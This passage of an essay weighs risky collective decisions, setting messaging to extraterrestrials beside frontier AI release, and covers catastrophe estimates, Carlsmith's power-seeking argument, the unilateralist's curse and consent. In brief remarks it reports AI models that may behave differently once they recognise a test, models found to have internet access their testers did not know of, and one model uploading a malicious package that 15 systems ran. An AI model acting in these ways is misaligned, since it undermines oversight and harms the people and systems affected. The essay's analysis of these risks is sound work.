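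His claim might still be true. He takes it from Penny, who had argued that only an actual detection could tell us whether contact is good or bad, and he says readers who find it obvious can skip the proof. He concludes that a policy of learning before doing can't justify a moratorium on METI, because there is nothing to learn until SETI succeeds.

This goes too far, because people can learn something useful, such as which planets have life, without settling the question. Haqq-Misra himself expects new telescopes to provide a better list of targets. A moratorium also doesn't have to last until people know more about aliens. Billingham and Benford want one that lasts until there is an international consensus, which people could reach without that knowledge. Haqq-Misra's argument does count against a moratorium that lasts "until we know it is safe". Such a moratorium could continue even after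 SETI succeeded, because finding one civilisation would not reveal the intentions of the others.

Haqq-Misra then offers three policies, each of which fills the gap with an assumption:

- *Precautionary malevolence* assumes that contact would do net harm, so nobody should transmit, at least until SETI succeeds.
- *Assumed benevolence* assumes that contact would do net good, so people should transmit when the price is right.
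- *Preliminary neutrality* sets ⟨*M*⟩ at zero, so that METI costs only the money spent on it. Anyone may listen or transmit until one of these activities succeeds, and then all transmission stops for a global discussion.

Haqq-Misra proposes the neutral policy himself, and says it takes no position on what aliens are like. But setting ⟨*M*⟩ at exactly zero assumes that the possible harms and benefits cancel out, which is as bold as either of the other assumptions. He also defends the policy on the ground that contact is unlikely, meaning that *p* is small. But a small *p* makes METI harmless only if the worst response isn't bad enough to outweigh it. These objections don't apply to the part of the policy in which he names in advance the event that would make everyone stop. Few people on either side have done this.

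### Two versions of precaution

Critics of a risky technology often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Almost everyone can accept the weak form, partly because it leaves open how much anyone should do. The strong form is that nobody may do something that might cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it won't.

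The strong form rules out METI. It also forbids silence, because nobody can show that silence won't end in catastrophe, since Penny's rescuer might exist and be waiting for a call. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in general terms in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that there are risks on every side, and that people think the principle gives them guidance only because they look at one side. Haqq-Misra notes that an extreme moratorium would also have to deal with city lights and traces of industry in the atmosphere, since distant astronomers might see them.

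METI's supporters fear their critics hold the strong form. Brin quotes Seth Shostak, who expects any consultation to end in a permanent ban, because if the worst outcome is lethal "there is no acceptable level of risk". Brin denies holding this view and says a careful study might well find the danger small enough for some METI to go ahead.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a way to keep some of the strong form's force. He argues that it is reasonable to focus on avoiding the worst outcome when we can't estimate the probabilities, we care little about what we would gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined. Critics of METI can easily meet the condition about gains, but they have more trouble showing that the threat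 is realistic.

A developer can't prove that a much more capable model is safe, and a government that stops the developer can't prove that nobody will die for lack of a discovery the model would have made. People care a great deal about such discoveries, so anyone who wants to focus on the worst case must show that it is fairly likely, not just possible.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Unlike METI's critics, people who worry about AI can offer numbers.

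| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate (2024) | Human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, median (2023) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, median (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
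| Superforecasters in the same tournament, median (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Some experts' views fall outside even this range. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

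The researchers' figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its results depend on how the question was worded. Respondents who were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The respondents evidently weren't basing their answers on a settled view.

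The forecasting tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute tried again with a small group of sceptics and worriers, who spent eight weeks on the subject. At the end, the worriers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. So it seems unlikely that they disagreed because either side hadn't heard the other's case.

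Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) shows what such a number can rest on. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan and act at a high level: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to use: 40%.
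- Some of the systems in use do seek power, with very damaging results: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The method lets a critic identify which step is wrong, but small disagreements multiply. Putting the first five steps at 80, 90, 60, 80 and 60 percent gives 20 percent overall, while putting them at 50, 70, 20, 50 and 20 percent gives 0.7 percent. All of these are reasonable guesses, yet the results differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

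The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price the risk of a car accident because there have been millions of them, they point out, but extinction by AI has no comparable past events and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. They are right that these numbers aren't measurements, and nobody should choose between a three-month delay and a six-month one because a median estimate moved from 4 percent to 6. But governments can't avoid acting on some view of the danger, and ignoring the estimates means treating it as negligible, which few of the forecasters believe it is. Even 0.38 percent of the world's population is about 30 million people. Some precautions are worth taking whether the risk is 0.38 percent or 20 percent, and governments don't have to wait for the experts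 to agree before taking them.

### What tests can settle

AI developers can at least run experiments. A single success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or more training may bring out an ability the testers missed. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss were meant to account for this possibility.

Rare behaviour is harder still to rule out. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves at a rate below about 3 in *n*. Three thousand clean trials show only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand, and a popular model may handle millions of requests a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials. Even then, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. Testers can also be wrong about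 the conditions of a test. Anthropic's testers mistakenly believed that their models had no internet access.

Tests provide much more evidence about some of Carlsmith's steps than others. They can show what a system can do and whether it seeks power in a simulated company, but they can hardly show whether governments and firms would notice a failure in time or be willing to switch off a system they had come to depend on.

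### Odds and acceptable odds

In the METI International programme, the philosopher Kelly Smith argues that even if all the experts agreed on the size of the risk, science could not determine how large a risk of total annihilation is reasonable to accept, because that judgement goes beyond the data. For the same reason, he thinks scientists have no right to make it for everyone else.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within that limit. The AI experts' estimate of 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, almost four times the limit.

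But the regulator was thinking of accidents that leave nearly everyone else alive. Most people would want a stricter limit for an accident that would kill everybody and prevent all future generations, and an expert on neural networks is no better qualified than anyone else to say how much stricter. People would also choose different limits. A person dying of a disease that AI might cure could sensibly accept odds that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, even if they both believed the same forecast.

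## How many others could act: the unilateralist's curse

People who disagree about how dangerous an act is, or how much danger is acceptable, won't all make the same choice. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and modelled it mathematically.

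One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, but almost nobody did. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they became the country's most hated pest. A more recent possible example is the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, worries about the one scientist in 100 who goes ahead with research that should not be done. Even if each of the 100 had only a 1 percent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 63 percent.

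### The model

Suppose an act has a true value *V* to the world, which is positive if the act does more good than harm. Any of *N* people could carry it out. They all want what is best for everyone, but none of them knows *V*. Each forms an estimate, *V* + *d*, where *d* is a random error, independent of everyone else's and as likely to be too high as too low. Each acts if their own estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. If the act is harmful, so that *V* is negative, the rest follows in three steps:

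1. A person wrongly acts when the error is big enough to make the act look good, which means that *d* is greater than −*V*. The probability of this is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).
2. The probability that this person holds back is *F*(−*V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* people hold back is *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.
3. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore *P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

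If an act has *V* = −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error, and *F*(1) is 0.841. A person deciding alone wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person wrongly acts is almost exactly 50 percent with four people, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

As the group grows, each member's judgement stays as good as before, and the average of their estimates comes closer to the true value. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which moves further away. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.2 above the true value and the highest of ten is 1.5 above it. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

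The chance that someone wrongly acts depends on how large the harm is relative to people's errors in estimating it. If *V* were −3, at least one of five people would wrongly act less than 1 percent of the time. This is reassuring for obviously terrible acts, but less so for AI, because experts disagree widely about the danger.

### When one person can block

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when everyone must agree. Bostrom and his co-authors give two examples. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld offers to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. In the United Nations Security Council, any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If an act is good, with *V* = +1, and any of five people can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58 percent of the time. With ten people, the figure is 82 percent.

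A group of five could also choose a rule between these extremes. On the model's assumptions, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for five people | Harmful act goes ahead (*V* = −1) | Good act doesn't (*V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

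A majority vote works best if wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad. When the act is irreversible, wrongly acting is worse, because the group can reconsider an act it has blocked but can't undo one it has carried out. That is a reason to require four votes out of five, even though this will delay some good acts. It is a weaker reason to give every government a veto, which would stop nearly everything, including acts that almost all of them wanted.

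Any frontier AI developer can release a dangerous model, and any can spoil a moratorium that works only if they all join. The curse applies just as much to a developer that breaks a good moratorium because it alone thinks the halt is a mistake as to one that releases a dangerous model.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity for well-meaning people who could each act, or each block an act, alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias that the group would otherwise have. The three ways to comply require quite different things.

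The most obvious remedy is to pool information. If the five people average their estimates and act on the result, they carry out the harmful act only 1.3 percent of the time, which is better than a vote. But they have to know who the others are and be willing to talk, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when biologists are deciding whether to publish instructions for making a virus. They may also still disagree afterwards. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. But real people start from different assumptions, and the forecasters who argued about AI risk for months hardly changed their minds.

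People who can't talk to each other can still discount their own optimism. Each person's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, so before acting, each should suppose that all the others have considered the question and decided against it, and estimate what the act is worth in that case. Careful bidders in an auction lower their bids for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be if the true values of possible acts follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to about 1. When four people follow this rule, the chance that one of them carries out our harmful act falls from 50 percent to 9 percent,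 but the chance that they miss an equally good act rises from almost zero to 6 percent.

This method needs no communication, but each person must have some idea of how many others could act, how large their errors are and how often such acts turn out well. It also works much better if everyone uses it. If one person in five raises their threshold to 1, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58 to 51 percent, so a conscientious developer surrounded by naive ones can reduce the risk only a little.

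The remaining method is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide for everyone, cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58 percent to 16 percent, because only one person's error then matters. A real vote is better, and its result depends on the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one. Where nobody can hold a vote, the paper suggests that people imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would be in favour. This removes only part of the bias, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

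All these versions require someone to set up the decision and people to obey it even when they think it is wrong. Deferring to existing laws or customs is easiest, but few exist for open-weight releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly. National laws don't solve the problem either if the effects cross borders. When every developer obeys its own government, the curse applies to governments instead, and the most permissive one determines whether a model can be released.

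### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on whether people discount their optimism without being told to. The 1,518 participants included elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and AI researchers. In each experiment, several people had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could impose an outcome on the rest. They usually imposed it too often. Many went ahead when the outcome looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

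In the experiments, people also sometimes declined to impose an outcome that looked good, because people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of one of these experiments, describes the game. A prize was equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opened A unless somebody insisted on B. Each player received a private hint about where the prize was and knew how reliable the hint was, from 51 to 100 percent. The players had to decide how reliable a hint in favour of B must be before they would insist on B. By Baldava's approximation of the results, players in groups of three set this threshold at about 76 percent when the prize was one cent, very close to the best choice of 75. In a group of 40 the best threshold is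 about 96 percent, but the players set theirs only one percentage point higher than in groups of three. If everyone in a group of 40 uses a threshold of 77 percent, the group opens the wrong box about 45 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin, compared with about 5 percent of the time at a threshold of 96 percent.

So the players were cautious enough for a group of three but failed to become more cautious as the group grew. Buyers make a similar mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which people made an offer to a seller who knew more than they did about the item's value. They offered 3.78 on average, when a rational buyer would have offered about 3, because they ignored what the seller's acceptance would reveal about the value. In a version where the same neglect makes buyers offer too little, they offered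 0.74 when they should have offered about 1.

This is mildly encouraging about frontier AI, where few can act and most of them say the stakes are high, and less encouraging about messages to the stars, which many more people can send. But the players in the experiments decided as individuals, and people in a company may not feel responsible in the same way. Hundreds of employees may contribute to a release, and each can reasonably think that someone else made the decision.

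### Developers who make the same mistakes

With five frontier developers, the model gives a 58 percent chance that one of them carries out the harmful act, and with a dozen it gives 87 percent. The higher figure may be the better guide for any act that doesn't have to happen immediately. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026 by approaching the performance of the best American models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from the following month, predicts that open models will stay about six months behind closed ones. If so, an act that only five developers could perform in January may be possible for several more by the summer.

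These percentages assume that the developers' errors are independent, which is plainly false. The developers read the same research and run many of the same tests. Their staff move between companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The companies also have similar incentives. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models.

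We can put this into the model by splitting each error into a part that all five developers share and a part that is each developer's own. The table gives the results for the same harmful act, with *V* = −1:

| Share of the variation in errors that is common to all five | Any one may act | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

The curse gets weaker as the developers become more alike, because five developers who always make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. Voting also becomes less useful. It still cuts the risk from 41 percent to 11 percent when half the variation is shared, but it makes no difference when all of it is shared.

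In the classical theory of juries, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, a large enough jury of independent and fairly competent people is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors see the same body of evidence, so their votes depend on that evidence and only indirectly on the truth. Adding jurors then makes the verdict more likely to match what the evidence suggests, but doesn't help if the evidence is misleading. Similarly, if every AI developer relies on tests that dangerous models can pass, bringing all the developers together to decide won't correct the mistake.

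The problem is worse if the developers share a bias. Suppose each developer makes an independent error, but they all also overrate the act by 1.5, perhaps because they would all profit from it. Each would then carry out the harmful act 69 percent of the time, and a majority would vote for it 83 percent of the time. Voting cancels errors that point in different directions, but it makes the wrong result more likely when most voters are wrong in the same direction.

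Developers do disagree in public about some things, including open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 urging the American government not to restrict these models, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories. Anthropic declined to sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's behalf that he didn't accept the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He was especially worried about biology, where an attacker might need only a capable model and ordinary materials, while a defence takes years.

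This disagreement has the structure of the model. If Amodei is right about biology, any one of the companies that disagree could still publish the weights. In the model, though, the actors are disinterested, and none of these companies is. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic would lose customers to those models. Such rivalry can lead a company to act even when it expects to do the world more harm than good, which is a different problem from the curse and needs different remedies.

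### Who should get a vote

Bostrom and his co-authors mostly imagine a vote among the people who are able to act, partly because those people are easy to identify. They are rightly uneasy about this. Some people can't act now because they decided earlier that the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards people who liked the idea.

In the model, a vote can fail to prevent the harmful act if only organisations that favour it take part. Suppose 100 organisations consider building the means to carry out our harmful act, and only those with a favourable estimate do so. About 16 will. If those 16 later vote among themselves, and none has changed its mind, they will approve the act unanimously. A vote of all 100 would have rejected it by about 84 to 16. Frontier developers are less uniform, since some of their staff joined because they were worried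 about AI. But people who think that nobody should build such systems rarely run companies that build them.

Letting outsiders vote may not solve the problem, because they may know too little. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives the hypothetical example of a few experts who have learned how to make HIV spread through the air. Others would need to know the finding to judge whether it should be published, but telling everyone would be the same as publishing it. The experts could at best imagine how others would vote if they knew.

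This objection is weaker for AI. A developer can let outside testers examine a model for weeks without publishing its weights, and a government institute can report what a model can do without explaining how to do it. People outside the industry also don't have the developers' incentives, and if they run their own tests, they don't have to rely entirely on the same evidence. Adding a few of these people to a vote would therefore do more to correct a bias that every developer has than adding another developer would.

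There is also an argument for excluding from a vote those who won't be bound by it. Suppose four countries agree to be bound by a vote on cooling the climate, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others' decisions when it won't let them influence its own. The same would apply to a developer that joined a vote on open-weight release but planned to publish its model regardless. Excluding the developer might also encourage it to agree to be bound, though it could still publish.

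The model covers only who would help the group reach the right answer. It does not answer the moral question of whether people deserve a say simply because the act affects them, even if their votes do not improve the answer.

### Mavericks and whistleblowers

The most natural objection to the principle of conformity is that it would have stopped a great deal of progress. "The Unilateralist's Curse" concedes that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. The 2013 version even called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church and abandon his work on the motion of the Earth. The 2016 version doesn't mention Galileo.

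*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on this concession. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was false. The essay argues that people who want to act alone already face pressure to conform, loyalty to friends, lawsuits and sometimes prison, and that a general principle against unilateral action would add to these deterrents. Where caution is needed, as with weapons, it argues that the dangers are well known and that well-meaning people acting alone do little of the harm. It concludes that those who want someone to stop should point to a specific harm.

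Bostrom and his co-authors answer that we may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong. They add that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference to authority, and that this deference has since declined, at least in science, where people win prizes for originality. They admit in the 2013 version that if the old deference persists, removing only the curse could make things worse.

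I find these answers reasonable but incomplete.

The mavericks in the essay mostly did things that would have done limited harm if they had failed. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily, and if Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have corrected him. Petrov's case even favours restraint, since he acted alone in declining to pass on a warning that might have started a nuclear war. History is also a poor guide to acts that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to record the ones that did.

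The curse still matters when there is a specific argument about harm, though the essay is right that a vague appeal to the curse could be used to stop anything. The optimistic developer has usually heard the argument and given it less weight than others did, and should reconsider if others with similar evidence held back. One reader's reply to the essay, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", preserves most of the value of mavericks. People need to form their own opinions, because a vote among people who copy each other is little more informative than one person's opinion.

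Whistleblowers are a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the voters could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. Another reader of the forum essay adds that some of the insiders had taken part in what the papers exposed, so they were hardly judging for the common good.

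A leak of this kind also lets more people take part in a decision. Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to decide about the war, and an employee who reveals that a company is hiding a failed safety test does the same for a decision about AI. A developer that publishes dangerous weights makes the decision for everyone else. The principle should therefore restrain the employee much less than the developer, unless the employee leaks the weights or the recipe for a weapon.

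### Coordination that strengthens the powerful

The 2013 version contains another objection, which was cut from the published paper. Groups that learn to act together become more powerful, and some of them are already too powerful. For example, the public would be safer if each boss of a criminal cartel left the cartel whenever he thought it best than if the bosses deferred to one another.

An agreement among five AI companies about who may release what would suit all five, even though they aren't a criminal cartel. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a version of this objection when it warns against concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models. Its signatories have commercial reasons to say so, but the worry is sound. It applies more to a vote held only among developers, which was already a poor way to correct their shared mistakes, than to a decision in which outsiders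 take part and whose reasons the public can read. In July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Their employers at least wouldn't control such an effort alone.

### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but doubts that it matters in every case. Many cities could each afford to start cooling the climate, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the whole world, because governments settle such matters through long negotiations. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. Most new businesses fail, but society gains when people keep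 starting them. In each case, the individual can safely be too optimistic because someone else will limit the damage.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, areas that governments regulate badly, and new technologies. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three. He also thought that large technology companies should worry more than small ones, because a large company can bring a product to a huge number of people before regulators respond, whereas regulators can restrain a small company later. This still seems right for hosted models, but open-weight releases are an exception, because even a small company can publish a model that no regulator will be able to withdraw.

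## Whose consent is needed

The people who would bear the consequences of an act can object that nobody asked them, even if the act is probably safe and everyone able to carry it out agrees on it. The philosopher Kelly Smith, who denies that science can settle how much risk is acceptable, raises this objection to messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). In the METI International programme, he calls it "scientific paternalism" for scientists to decide on their own to send messages, and argues that only "something like the informed consent of humanity" could justify METI.

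### Doctors and patients

Smith grants that the risk may be extremely small, but it isn't zero, and the worst outcome is the death of everything on Earth. He compares scientists who would accept that risk for everyone to doctors who choose for their patients. A surgeon who is sure that an operation with a 99 percent chance of success is worthwhile still must not operate if the patient refuses. For the same reason, a better estimate of METI's danger wouldn't settle who may accept it.

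The comparison is imperfect, because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, while one person who refused METI would decide for everyone. A closer comparison is public health, where an elected council or a health authority can decide to add fluoride to a city's water without asking each resident. Smith's phrase "something like" leaves room for this, and he admits that nobody could ever meet the requirement perfectly. Gertz instead compares METI to medical experiments, which an ethics board must approve. An experiment, like METI, may not benefit the people who bear the risk. But medical research normally needs their consent as well as the board's approval.

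A scientist who had signed a 2015 statement by researchers at Berkeley against messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) wrote in Huffington Post that "nobody elected us." The scientist had access to a telescope that could send a message, but denied that this gave anyone the right to speak for the Earth. In *Active SETI Is Not Scientific Research*, Michaud argues that METI is a matter of policy rather than research, because its purpose is to provoke a response from someone whose intentions we don't know. He concludes that astronomers have no special authority over it. In the later *Seeking Contact* (2014), he adds that the rest of us can't opt out of the consequences of a reply, as someone who distrusts an airline can by taking the train.

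Michaud asks for less than Smith does. He wants international consultation before anyone sends a signal stronger than the Earth's radio leakage. A sender could follow this rule without anyone's consent, by consulting every government and transmitting even if they all objected.

AI developers need to publish safety results to get people's consent, but publishing them isn't enough, just as a surgeon who has described an operation must still ask the patient to agree to it. People may also reasonably decline to rely on the results. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver, concluding that it is empty, and still sensibly refusing when somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He adds that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

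### If everyone had to agree

The strictest standard is that nobody may put others at risk without their actual consent. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, people may do hardly anything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that my right not to be killed by you can't include a right that you never drive a car in my town.

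Requiring actual consent gives every member of society a veto, according to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article. If only one person in a million objected to a new AI model, 8,000 people could each stop it. Someone dying of cancer could not veto the delay, because the rule requires consent only for acting. Babies and the unborn can't consent to anything.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to save such a right and finds serious practical problems with both. One is to require consent only for risks above some threshold. Nobody has found a principled place to set the threshold, and small risks add up. If it were a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, 20 developers could each stay below it by imposing a risk of 1 in 20,000, but together they would expose everyone to ten times the threshold.

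The alternative is to allow the risk but make whoever imposes it compensate the people harmed. The philosopher Endörfer thinks this could be an important part of a compromise when an activity is highly beneficial and a ban would be extremely costly. Compensation would suit the owners of the 15 computer systems that ran the malicious package one of Anthropic's models uploaded. It can't work for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive the money. The sums would also be absurdly large. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people, with each life valued at only $1 million, has an expected cost of $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

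Actual consent is still the right standard where the people at risk are few and easy to find. A developer that wants to test an AI agent on somebody's website can ask the owner first. If the owner refuses, the developer can use another site or build a copy, so the veto does little harm.

### A say instead of a veto

The all-affected principle is less demanding. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which could be one vote among many. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that even this is hard to apply, because we don't know who should take part in a decision until we know what they will decide. Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights. Keeping them may affect only its customers and competitors, but publishing them may affect everyone.

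Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything, and that it pointed towards something like a world government. A less sweeping option is to limit what any group may do to outsiders.

Nozick had already given a good reason to think the principle is too broad. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The suitors have an interest in her decision but no right to a particular answer. A software company that loses customers to a better AI model is in much the same position. A person who might die in an epidemic that the model helped someone start has a stronger claim, because people have a right not to be killed. Workers who lose their jobs to AI fall somewhere between,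 since most countries let employers replace workers with machines but also hold that those workers are owed something.

If we limit the principle to serious harms that people have a right to be free from and can't escape, most AI decisions, such as setting prices or releasing a slightly better translator, need no vote outside the company. Publishing a model that could help make a biological weapon does need one, and so does training a model that its own developer thinks might be impossible to control. Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017) quotes a similar proposal from the journalist Steven Johnson, who wants global oversight for a special class of decisions, such as those about METI and superintelligent computers. Otherwise, he says, "the gamblers will always set the agenda". But he would include anything with even the slightest risk of extinction, which would bring the paralysis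 back, since someone can imagine a route to disaster from a great deal of ordinary research.

Future people have the most at stake and can't vote. Wales has a commissioner to speak for future generations, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. A commissioner like this would have to guess what our descendants would want. Opponents of a risky AI decision would say that future people want to exist, and supporters would say that they would be grateful for cures found sooner. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large decisions change who is born, so many of the people we were protecting would never have lived if we had chosen otherwise. We can say with more confidence that future people would want some choices left to them, which is a reason to seek wider agreement before doing something irreversible.

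### Consent through governments

People usually consent to shared risks through representatives. The scientist in the Huffington Post wanted the United Nations General Assembly to set the rules for METI. Every state has one vote there, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority.

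A vote weighted by population would correct this, but many governments would still not represent the people they govern. The V-Dem Institute, which studies democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72 percent of the world's people live under autocracies. Gertz worries that Kim Jong Un is free to send a message on behalf of all mankind. In the General Assembly, Kim's government would also cast the vote of 26 million North Koreans who can't remove it. Elected governments can fail minorities too. A reader of Centauri Dreams, whose people lost their country after "first contact" and now live as a poor minority on land that others own, expected contact with aliens to end much the same way. The government that took such a people's land would be the one to accept the risk on their behalf.

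Governments may also give no answer. The International Academy of Astronautics took a proposal for how to decide on METI to the United Nations in 2000, and according to the nine critics who wrote in Centauri Dreams, the UN "noted the report and filed it". The lack of an objection is not permission, because a government that hasn't considered a question hasn't agreed to anything.

Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes Cosmic Call, a private project to send messages from a radio dish in Ukraine, which one government briefly halted. Two men wrote the message, about 20 people helped send it, and the project cost around $100,000, much of it from small donations. In 1999, after the signal had gone to the first of four stars, press coverage alarmed the Ukrainian space agency, and it stopped the transmission. The astronomer Alexander Zaitsev hurried to Kyiv to reassure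 the officials, and they let him continue. An agency of one state, after hearing from a strong supporter of the project, allowed a message whose consequences would fall on everyone.

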